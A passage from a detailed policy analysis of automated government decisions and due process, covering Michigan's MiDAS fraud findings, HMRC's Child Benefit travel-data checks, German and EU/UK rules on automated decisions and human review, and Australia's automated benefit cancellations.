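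If Anna disputed the twelve-week absence, Article 18 would require HMRC to stop relying on that entry unless an exception applied, but it would not require HMRC to keep paying her. The article is also less useful when a fact is missing, because there may be no entry to restrict.

| Design | Time to respond | The person's position while waiting | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Verify mismatch | Up to 10 federal working days to decide, then 8 to contact the agency | Keeps the job and pay | The employer may dismiss them |
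| Request for evidence | Up to 12 weeks | No decision; existing permits can run out | USCIS may refuse the application |
| Notice of incompleteness | A reasonable period that the lender sets | No loan yet | The lender may drop the application |
| GDPR Article 18 | None for the person; the organisation normally has a month to respond | Use of the disputed data is restricted | Does not apply, since the person starts the process |

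### What silence can prove

No organisation can wait forever for a reply, so if none comes, the reviewer can eventually decide on the evidence in the file. But a failure to reply is weak evidence against the person unless people with something to hide are much less likely to reply than others.

In an invented example, an agency has overpaid 1,000 people, of whom 100 lied and 900 made honest mistakes. It writes to all of them, and 60% of the liars and 50% of the others don't reply. That leaves 510 people who didn't reply, of whom 60, or about 12%, are liars. Liars made up 10% of the original group, so a missing reply is almost no evidence that someone lied.

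The right response to an unanswered letter also depends on what the person stands to lose. If a lender drops a loan application because the applicant didn't reply, the applicant only has to apply again. For a continuing benefit, a cautious agency would send a reminder, then phone, and then suspend payment with a promise to restore it in full if the evidence arrives. An accusation of fraud needs positive evidence of dishonesty, and a failure to reply doesn't provide it.

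### Michigan's MiDAS

For almost two years, Michigan's unemployment agency treated unanswered questions as proof of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the text of a 2023 judgment by a federal appeals court, describes the procedure:

1. MiDAS flagged a claim, in some cases after the person had stopped receiving benefits, and sent a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and space for a statement.
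2. If the person didn't return it, or chose certain answers, a set of fixed if-then rules produced a finding of fraud.
3. The agency sent notices of the finding, which gave the person 30 days to protest.
4. If it received no protest, the finding became final and the person could owe repayment and penalties.
5. The state later collected the money by refusing new benefits, taking tax refunds or deducting it from wages.

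Not replying could therefore count against the same person twice, first as proof of fraud and then as acceptance of the finding. Someone who had found a job and stopped claiming had little reason to expect either letter. A lower court found that the questionnaires were not specific enough about the alleged wrongdoing, which would have made them hard to answer anyway. The state auditor concluded in April 2016 that inadequate notices had prevented accused people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

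Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an early, partial review. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which cover fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

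| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

Appeals had resolved only another 4,955 cases. Most people therefore didn't appeal, and the agency had been wrong about most of those who didn't. The figures include people who had answered the questionnaire, so they don't give a separate error rate for those who hadn't. But they are strong evidence that failing to appeal is a poor indicator of guilt.

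Most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had no evidence about their intent, which a finding of fraud depended on. Some of the other reversals resembled the Australian Robodebt cases, because the agency had used an employer's quarterly wage figures and later learned that the person hadn't earned that money in the weeks they claimed for.

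The error rate was much lower when an investigator was involved, though the agency may have referred stronger cases to investigators. Even so, 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud, and the investigators were working from files that already contained a computer-generated accusation.

The agency began refunding more than US$20.8 million. A separate class action over seized wages and tax refunds began in 2015. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 could join, so another deadline excluded some of the people the state had wronged. In 2022 the same court allowed claims for damages. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*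 (2024) announced that a US$20 million settlement had received final approval in January 2024.

The federal case went worse for claimants. In 2019 the appeals court let it proceed because the claimants alleged that Michigan had cut off current benefits without warning, which *Goldberg* clearly forbids. By 2023 only four claimants remained, and the evidence showed that the state had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before taking their money. No earlier case clearly prohibited that, so the court held the two remaining officials immune, without ruling on whether the questionnaires and notices were lawful. A 30-day window can therefore help an agency in court even if few people understand the letter that starts it.

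### Medicaid work requirements

The next large test of how states handle unanswered letters is the Medicaid work requirement. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets it at 80 hours a month of work or another approved activity. Most states start in January 2027, but Nebraska had already begun by June 2026. If states find no proof in existing data, they must send a notice of noncompliance and allow 30 days for a reply before they refuse or end coverage, according to *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements*, a summary by the National Association of Counties.

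The underlying statute, the 2025 budget law H.R. 1, has better rules for the waiting period than MiDAS did. The 30 days start when the person receives the notice, and people who already have coverage keep it during that time. Before removing anyone, the state must also check whether they qualify for Medicaid on other grounds. New applicants get the same 30 days but wait without coverage.

Because payroll and medical data have the gaps already described, many of the notices will go to people who comply or are exempt.

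CMS expects 15% of the people subject to the rule to lose coverage, either because they don't comply or for procedural reasons, according to Sellers Dorsey's *Summary of Community Engagement Interim Final Rule*. This combined figure doesn't show how many people would lose coverage despite meeting the rules. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, suppose that data clear 700 and the other 300 get a notice. Of those 300, 80 don't comply, 150 prove that they comply or are exempt, and 70 could prove it but never reply. The state removes 150 people, or 15% of the group, though nearly half of them met the rules. The total would also be 15% if all 150 had failed to comply. The real split is unknown.

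On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered states an optional six-month grace period on Medicaid work requirements, as Landi (2026) reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. The requirement still begins in January. States that accept will assess people's compliance but, before July 2027, will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing the requirement, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026). States have until 11 December to choose, and those that decline can start removing people in January.

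The delay in effect pauses every case at once. During it, a state could phone a random sample of the people who ignored their notices and count how many were working or exempt, without anyone losing their health insurance over a wrong answer.

### How holds fail

Some holds never end. After MiDAS stopped automatically accusing people of fraud, Michigan left many cases undecided during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 8 December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of the unpaid claims may have been filed by criminals in other people's names, so Michigan may not have owed money on all of them. But anyone whose unpaid claim was valid had in effect been refused, without a decision to appeal against. An overall time limit helps only if missing it has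 a consequence. One option is to resume payment when the person has sent everything the agency asked for and the agency has missed its deadline.

Automated systems can also act on a case despite a hold. In May 2025, E-Verify's *Alert* (2025) warned employers that a system error might have produced final nonconfirmations for workers who had already visited an SSA office to resolve a mismatch. The error affected cases employers referred between 9 April and 5 May. E-Verify told employers to create new cases and not to dismiss anyone because of the faulty results, but an employer who had acted promptly could already have dismissed someone.

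A benefits agency could easily make a similar mistake if a nightly program checks for missed deadlines but not for replies. Every program that can stop a payment or start a collection should check the state of the case immediately before acting, including programs that a debt collector runs on its own copy of the data. Staff can test this by putting a fictional claimant's case on hold, letting the deadline pass, and checking whether the payments change.

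Finally, a deadline can expire before the letter arrives, or leave too little time to answer it. Suppose an agency dates a letter 1 June and allows 14 days. A contractor prints it on the 4th, it arrives on the 10th, and a posted reply takes three days. The claimant has two days to find a document from a foreign hospital. Counting the 14 days from receipt would solve this, but agencies usually know only when they sent a letter. They can assume a delivery date, let people show that the letter came later, and pause the deadline if the post office returns the envelope.

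Deadlines should also pause when people can't use the channel for replying. E-Verify went offline from 1 to 9 October 2025 during a government shutdown, and afterwards gave workers more time to contest mismatches. ADP TotalSource, a payroll company, told employers they could extend the date on a worker's notice by hand, adding six federal working days. This was sensible, but a worker whose employer didn't make the change would still have had a notice showing the old deadline.

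## The UK child benefit checks of 2024 to 2026

HMRC has used travel data to check Child Benefit claims in three stages: a pilot in 2024, a first rollout from August 2025 and a second rollout from March 2026. Each stage started from Home Office data suggesting that a claimant had left the UK and stayed away. The stages differed in how much staff checked before they wrote to a family, what proof they asked for and when they stopped payments. The table draws on the National Audit Office report of June 2026 and on figures that Marks sent to Parliament that September.

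| | Pilot | First rollout | Second rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys covered | Flights in the last 12 months | Flights in the last five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check | Before contact, by experienced staff | Moved to the end; a simplified version from late October 2025 | Before contact |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | 73 for travellers to most of Europe, 18 for others | 15 |
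| Payments | Suspended at once | Suspended at once | Suspended if no reply comes within a month |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |

### What the travel data recorded

Carriers submit passenger details before a journey, so the data show who intended to travel, including people who then cancelled or missed the flight. The UK does not currently collect border-control data when people leave, and the Home Office's records of arrivals were not on the systems it uses for sharing data. HMRC therefore had no other border data to confirm that someone had boarded a plane or come home.

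In travel records, a cancelled trip could look like emigration. *'Deeply troubling'*, an article by The Detail, the Northern Irish news site that first exposed the problem, describes a woman who lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she never made, because the wedding she was due to attend did not go ahead. Another woman was in intensive care with sepsis when she supposedly emigrated. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to somebody else. A single parent in east Yorkshire, who had no passport, received a letter about her supposed move to Spain. She took it for a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped.

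The data could also miss return journeys, such as Anna's ferry crossing. A family that flew from Belfast and returned through Dublin crossed the Irish land border, and the data did not record that crossing either.

As the Home Office had warned, the data alone could not establish residency, so the number of eligible families who lost money depended largely on how HMRC used the list.

### The pilot

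The law that allowed the two departments to share data required a pilot first. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches from the random sample of 200,000 claimants. Staff removed 79 for simple reasons, such as a claimant's death or a government posting abroad.

Experienced compliance staff then searched payroll records for the other 4,183. This took some judgement, since payroll data can show a company pension for someone who has no job, and a director can draw a salary from a British company while living abroad. The staff cleared 527 people, or 12% of the original matches, and HMRC opened enquiries on the other 3,656. At first HMRC also invited claimants to telephone interviews, but it stopped because few attended.

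HMRC eventually found 61% of the 3,656 flagged people ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. The evaluation that led to the rollout had overstated how often the flags were right. As quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, it counted only 933 eligible people, whereas the auditors later counted 1,411. The difference of 478 is about 18% of the people HMRC had first treated as ineligible. Successful appeals probably explain most of it, since The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that around 14% of ineligible findings were overturned on appeal.

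### The first rollout

HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the rollout. When they were not available in time, it hired temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the claimant's payments had stopped.

Operations and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, where they also agreed a longer form. The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information about people who can still claim from Europe under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But HMRC sent the new 14-page letter to everyone whose flight went to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), including British families back from a holiday. It had not tested the form on anyone. Claimants also had to supply return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a GP's summary of medical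 records.

The third change, which was unplanned, extended the Home Office search from 12 months to five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A long absence in 2021 might reveal an old overpayment, but it is poor evidence of where a family lives in 2025. The longer search period also picked up parents whose child was born after the trip.

HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these changes. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing about the changes, because it regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit. The board now asks organisations once a year whether they have changed anything.

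HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, decided whether to suspend each payment. This gave little protection, because the staff had not made the one check that would have cleared thousands of claimants.

The rollout started slowly, which could have given HMRC time to spot the problem. By mid-September it had opened about 2,000 enquiries, and all but about 240 were still active when it raised the pace from a few hundred a week to several thousand. Calls from claimants rose in early October, and around the middle of the month HMRC realised it had to act. In the two weeks from 13 October it still opened 9,839 more enquiries, about two-fifths of the total.

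HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October. Staff ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November without needing anything from the claimants. HMRC also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

### Northern Ireland and the size of the pilot

Of the 826 people in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry, 744 (90%) were eligible. In PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, suggests that the pilot missed the problem because it probably included only 140 cases from Northern Ireland.

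A sample of 140 should have been enough to reveal an error rate anywhere near that high. If 90% of those people had been eligible, HMRC would have found about 126 eligible, compared with 64 at the pilot's overall rate of 46%. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Either the problem was much milder in the pilot or, more likely, nobody looked at the Northern Irish results separately. HMRC had a reason to check them, because it already knew that the data had gaps on routes through Ireland.

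However, the land border explains little of the national result. Excluding Northern Ireland would raise the share of ineligible people in the first rollout only from 39% to about 40%.

### Why the first rollout found fewer ineligible people

HMRC calculated its published rates for the pilot and the first rollout on different bases. The pilot's 61% excludes people cleared by the payroll check because their cases never became enquiries, while the first rollout's rate includes them because their cases already had. The National Audit Office put both stages on the same base by counting every match that HMRC investigated. The figures are from April 2026.

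| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The clearest result came from moving the payroll check from before suspension to after it. In the pilot, the 527 people cleared by the check kept their payments, and HMRC suspended payments for 34% of matches before finding them eligible. In the first rollout, that share rose to 59% because the 5,327 people cleared by the check lost their payments first. It would have been 37% if HMRC had checked payroll before suspending anyone. The National Audit Office press release refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning, which seems to leave out the people cleared by payroll. Including them, the number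 was over 14,000.

The fall from 54% to 38% is harder to explain. HMRC initially attributed it to telephone confirmation, and the auditors agreed that accepting a claimant's word had probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also said that the simplified payroll check was less thorough than the original and tended to favour the claimant.

If 54% of the rollout's matches had really been ineligible, HMRC should have found about 12,770 ineligible people, so this explanation has to account for roughly 3,760 more than it found. If HMRC wrongly cleared all 3,760 after an enquiry, by telephone or on documents, they would make up more than four in ten of the 8,829 people cleared that way. Payroll-check errors and unsettled cases could reduce that share, but it still seems high.

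Part of the answer may be that the pilot's 54% was too high, since it may include eligible people who never replied. If so, when HMRC accepted confirmation by telephone in 2025, it may have cleared eligible people whom it would have refused in the pilot for lack of documents. HMRC could test this by rechecking a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone.

The two stages also differed in ways unrelated to the telephone. The five-year window brought in older absences, which may be weaker evidence that someone lives abroad now. The long form may have made eligible people give up, which would raise the ineligible rate. HMRC opened enquiries on only 23,794 of the 40,537 matches it received for the rollout. It removed 2,077 in early checks and postponed the rest, so the cases it investigated may not be typical of the whole list.

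### Rates that changed as cases closed

News reports on the rollout gave very different numbers. The Detail reported 14,994 people as eligible and 1,019, or 4.3% of everyone targeted, as ineligible at the end of November 2025, with 7,781 cases still open. In January, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that the number reinstated had risen further. An internal HMRC document had forecast that 64% would be ineligible, so the scheme looked like an almost complete failure.

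Unfinished cases caused much of the confusion. Eligible people often had a reason to reply quickly, and the payroll check cleared thousands of them at once. Confirming that someone was ineligible generally took longer, probably because many never replied and HMRC had to wait for their deadlines to pass. According to monthly figures Marks later published, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible. The share reached 41% by the end of February and fell to 39% by July, as some people successfully challenged their decisions.

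HMRC had also miscounted the people found eligible by the end of December, first reporting about 17,000 and later 12,800. Marks told MPs in March 2026 that quality checks had shown the exercise to be more effective than HMRC had thought. Rates based on the first cases to close may be unreliable, so anyone judging such a scheme needs to know how many cases are still open.

### Savings, calls and compensation

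HMRC estimates that the pilot prevented about £15 million in wrong payments and the first rollout about £60 million. It had expected £128 million in the rollout's first year, assuming it would find 20,475 ineligible claims. The £60 million comes to about £6,450 for each of the 9,300 people HMRC found ineligible, or roughly three years of benefit for a family of average size. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how long these families would have kept claiming undetected.

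Based on the pilot, HMRC had forecast that the scheme, together with some smaller checks, would save £366 million over five years and return about £14 for every £1 spent. Government departments usually look for a return of at least £3. The scheme could fall well short of its forecast and still meet that threshold, but by June 2026 HMRC had not worked out what the repairs had cost.

That calculation left out much of the burden. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout, nearly one for every enquiry. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families typically waited to get their money back. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries about people who proved eligible, so about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting for a final answer at the start of January.

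By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63 each. It cited these low figures and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience, but they are weak evidence because people had to show financial loss or distress to be paid. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible people who lost payments received compensation, and many of the others may not have known they could ask for it or may not have thought it worth the trouble.

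The National Audit Office concluded that the travel data had addressed a real weakness in HMRC's checks and that the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods. But it criticised HMRC for suspending payments to more eligible people than it needed to. It recommended that HMRC reassess a scheme's risks whenever it can't staff the scheme as planned, and measure claimants' experience as well as the fraud and error it finds. MPs have been harsher. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the page for an inquiry that took evidence until July, notes that the Treasury Committee had criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier.

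### The second rollout

HMRC has restored the early payroll check. It also now excludes from the checks people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, parents whose child was born after the absence, and people it already knows are eligible under an international agreement. The travel data now include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains, so a return by either should no longer look like an absence.

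If claimants don't reply within the first month, HMRC suspends their payments and gives them another month before it decides. They need to send only tickets and bank statements, which they have been able to submit online since April. The long questionnaire now goes only to people whose first reply suggests that the withdrawal agreement may cover them.

HMRC limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week at first, and to 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries. The weekly limits would have allowed fewer than 2,000, so it must have gone well above 100 a week by the summer. It has since made the scheme part of its normal work.

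Advice groups still had concerns about the new letters. One told HMRC that a month was tight when its letters can take weeks to arrive. Another wanted the letters to ask whether the person had travelled at all. The new form has a route for people who did not travel as planned.

By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. Marks compared this with 39% in the first rollout and presented it as a sign that the changes were working. But the 39% was calculated from a total that included people cleared by payroll records, whom the new procedure removes before an enquiry begins. Without them, about half of the first rollout's claimants were ineligible too. On these early figures, a family that gets a letter is about as likely to be eligible as before. The share found ineligible may well rise, since only 16% of the new cases had closed and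 in the first rollout the ineligible cases mostly finished last.

### Separating the effects of the changes

The evidence on the payroll check is the strongest, because HMRC eventually ran it on the same people whose payments it had stopped. The 5,327 restored payments show roughly how many suspensions HMRC could have avoided by running the check first. The check was inexpensive and changed what HMRC did, but it cleared only 38% of the people who turned out to be eligible. It misses claimants who are self-employed or live on benefits.

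No comparison isolates the effect of suspending payments immediately, because the pilot and the first rollout both did so and the second rollout also changed several other things. Eligible people who reply within the month clearly gain from the wait, since they now lose nothing. It is less clear whether people reply as readily when payments continue. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document that gives "prompting customers to contact us" as one reason for suspension. It is plausible that suspension has this effect, but HMRC has not published the reply rates needed to test it. The low number of closures by July isn't good evidence either way, because many of the enquiries were probably only weeks old.

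The effect of the long form is also unknown. HMRC could not readily identify from its records who had received it, so nobody can compare their outcomes with those of people who received the shorter form.

The length of the search window matters most for HMRC's next step. Marks expects the five-year savings to fall below the £350 million in the 2024 Budget, and HMRC is working with the Home Office on proposals that include looking further back again. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before the claim began and to avoid investigating the same person twice. Before looking further back, HMRC could sort the first rollout's cases by date of absence and check whether the older flags were right as often as the recent ones.

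## Letting the person's circumstances into the decision

HMRC's latest enquiry form lets claimants report that they did not travel as planned. This answer helps only if someone with authority considers it before the payments stop, or can undo the decision afterwards. The law provides several ways to bring a person's circumstances into a decision, and each needs a matching step in the system.

| Legal route | When the circumstance comes in | Step the system needs |
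|---|---|---|
| Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, section 24(1) | Before the decision | A way to detect statements the software can't assess, and a queue for officials |
| Germany's Fiscal Code, section 150(7) | Before | A text field in the tax return that sends the case to an official |
| GDPR Article 22, where an exception allows automation | After | A way to ask for a reviewer who can change the result |
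| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | After | An explanation of the decision, a way to reply to it, and a reviewer who can change it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | A control for disregarding or reversing a result |
| A law that grants discretion | At the decision | A separate question about whether to use the power |

### Routing cases out under German law

Since January 2017, German authorities have been able to issue some decisions without an official taking part. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows this only if legislation permits automation for that type of case and the decision leaves the authority no discretion and no room to judge for itself whether the case meets a vague requirement. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) gives online vehicle registration and broadcasting-fee notices as examples.

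The same reform added a third sentence to section 24(1). It requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider facts the person has stated that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not establish. The system then sends the case to an official. The case can return to automatic processing if the official changes only a detail such as an address, but the official completes the case if the new fact affects the result.

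This safeguard matters more because German authorities can skip the usual hearing when they use automatic equipment. The person's own statement may then be the only way the authority learns of a fact. But software that reads only numbers and tick boxes will miss an explanation in an attached letter. Designers can reduce this problem by routing any case with an attachment or free text out of automated processing.

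Tax and social security authorities have a broader power to automate. They don't need separate legislation for each type of case, but they can decide a case without an official only if there is no reason to involve one. Ludwigs and Velling argue that a legal term that is hard to apply is such a reason. The term "unreasonable", as applied to an employer's pay cut in the Colorado unemployment case, would probably be hard enough to apply.

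### A tax return that uses the free-text field

Section 150(7) of Germany's Fiscal Code requires tax return forms to include a field for information that the taxpayer thinks calls for review by an official. An entry there takes the return out of fully automatic processing. The Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer) had asked for such a field. *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, the Chamber's note for members, explains that taxpayers can use the field to request a closer look at a legal question or to declare that they have departed from the tax authority's interpretation.

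Lena, an invented taxpayer, wants to deduct the cost of driving to work. German law normally counts the shortest road route, but accepts a longer one if it is clearly better for traffic and the employee uses it regularly. The shortest route is 18 km, and Lena drives 26 km.

1. She enters 26 km. Software that compared this with a map could mistake the extra 8 km for an error.
2. She marks the free-text field and writes: "The 18 km road goes through the city centre and takes 25 minutes longer when I commute. I have used the 26 km route every working day this year."
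3. The system routes her return out. It doesn't have to understand her explanation, only to detect that she has used the field.
4. An official compares the two journeys, asks for evidence if necessary, and decides whether the longer road qualifies.
5. The tax office issues her assessment. If it allows only 18 km, she can object, and her reason is already on file.

Lena's note contains a fact that matters under the ordinary rule, as Anna's hospital treatment did. The official applies that rule to the fact, so Lena isn't asking for an exception.

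The Chamber advises against marking the field on every return, because that would defeat the purpose of automation and provoke a reaction from the tax authority. It recommends marking the field when the adviser would once have enclosed a cover letter. It also warns that taxpayers who deliberately leave the field blank when they should have used it could be accused of a tax offence.

This advice works for professionals, who know which claims are unusual. Someone filling in the form alone may not know that the law accepts a longer route, and they can't learn this from an empty text box. A specific question beside the distance field, such as "Is this the shortest road? If not, why do you use it?", would probably catch more of these cases.

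### Challenging an automatic decision in the EU and UK

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data protection authorities read it as a ban with exceptions, and they don't count a reviewer who simply approves every result as human involvement. Rijo (2026) lists the exceptions in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must provide its own suitable safeguards.

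Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice affect how a person can get a missing circumstance considered. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the court held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency may therefore need its own reviewer, because the score may already have harmed the applicant by the time the lender sees it. In February 2025, the court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Without that explanation, an applicant would struggle to work out which circumstances the system had ignored.

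The UK has moved away from the ban. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide four safeguards:

- information about the decision
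- a chance to make representations
- human intervention
- a way to contest the result

The rules apply when nobody has had "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can define that phrase further by regulation.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including health data. Software alone can make a significant decision based even partly on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. These rules matter here because people's circumstances are often medical. If HMRC built software that read hospital letters and applied the twelve-week limit, it would have to meet one of these conditions or involve an official.

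### What the UK regulator asks of reviewers

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the draft guidance it published on 31 March, covers *human intervention*, the review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. An organisation can't meet this duty with spot checks, because the person has to start the review.

The ICO wants this reviewer to have the same authority and training as someone who takes part before a decision, and access to all the relevant data and original facts the system used. The reviewer should consider these together with any new evidence from the person. For someone whose record is incomplete, the new evidence is the most important part, because rechecking the old data would only find the same gap.

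The organisation should also record how the reviewer reached the result and monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. It must act on a request within one month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

The ICO says an organisation "must" carry out a review that could change the decision, but only that it "should" consider new evidence and keep the record. Even so, ignoring the evidence in a review would be hard to reconcile with the person's legal right to make representations.

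None of the four safeguards puts the decision on hold. If software alone had stopped Anna's benefit, she could have gone without about £350 while she waited three months for a review.

The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO's consultation notice (2026) gives 29 May as the closing date. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products".

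Regulations described in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) also require the regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Designers can use the March draft as a guide to the regulator's thinking, but the binding rules are in Articles 22A to 22D.

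### The EU AI Act's oversight and explanation rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse a result and to stop the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that an organisation made using certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike GDPR Article 22, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part.

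The EU has postponed Article 14. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the timetable in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
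| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so people may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

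Even when Article 14 applies, it will give overseers control over the system but no new power over the legal rule. An official who could override the system still could not have extended the eight-week limit for the claimant in *GL*. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Many benefit systems work that way. Michigan's MiDAS, for example, used fixed if-then rules to accuse people of fraud.

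### Australia's missing step

Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments to receive benefits. Since 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that counts missed tasks and moves people towards harsher penalties. Someone who reaches the final stage can lose one week's payment for a first failure, two weeks' for a second, and then have the benefit cancelled. They must then wait four weeks and apply again. At the standard rates in 2025, that meant losing between about A$1,430 and A$1,670.

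Until April 2022, the law required an official to impose the penalty if a person in the final stage had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may". The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. That person might have no good excuse, but cancelling their benefit could still be the wrong response. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happened after this change.

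| Question | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | Practice until July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides | An official decides | An official decided |
| If not, is cancellation the right response? | The law requires it | An official decides | Nobody decided; the software cancelled the benefit |

When an official recorded that a person had no excuse, the software cancelled the payment at once. It had no step for the second question, and the officials didn't consider it either. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

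They affected 964 people. Some text copies of the report show 9642 because the mark for footnote 2 runs into the number, but the report's timeline confirms 964. Another 45 people lost their benefit automatically after the July 2024 pause, under a related provision that the department did not pause until September.

Nobody knows how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered the question. The department is reviewing each case and arranging compensation.

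An official took part in every cancellation but decided only whether the person had an excuse. A simple check for a "human in the loop" would have found the official but missed this limit. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, an auditor needs to know which questions the human answered and whether the law requires an answer to any others.

The employment department believed that the amendment only gave legal support to its existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia, which pays benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting about it as "critically important", but then accepted the department's assurance that nothing would change. Later quality checks missed the problem because both agencies assumed that the software already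 followed the law.

External lawyers raised the issue in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman wasn't sure the department should have stopped them in September, but concluded that the March draft gave it enough reason to act. By continuing the cancellations, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that it was acting unlawfully.

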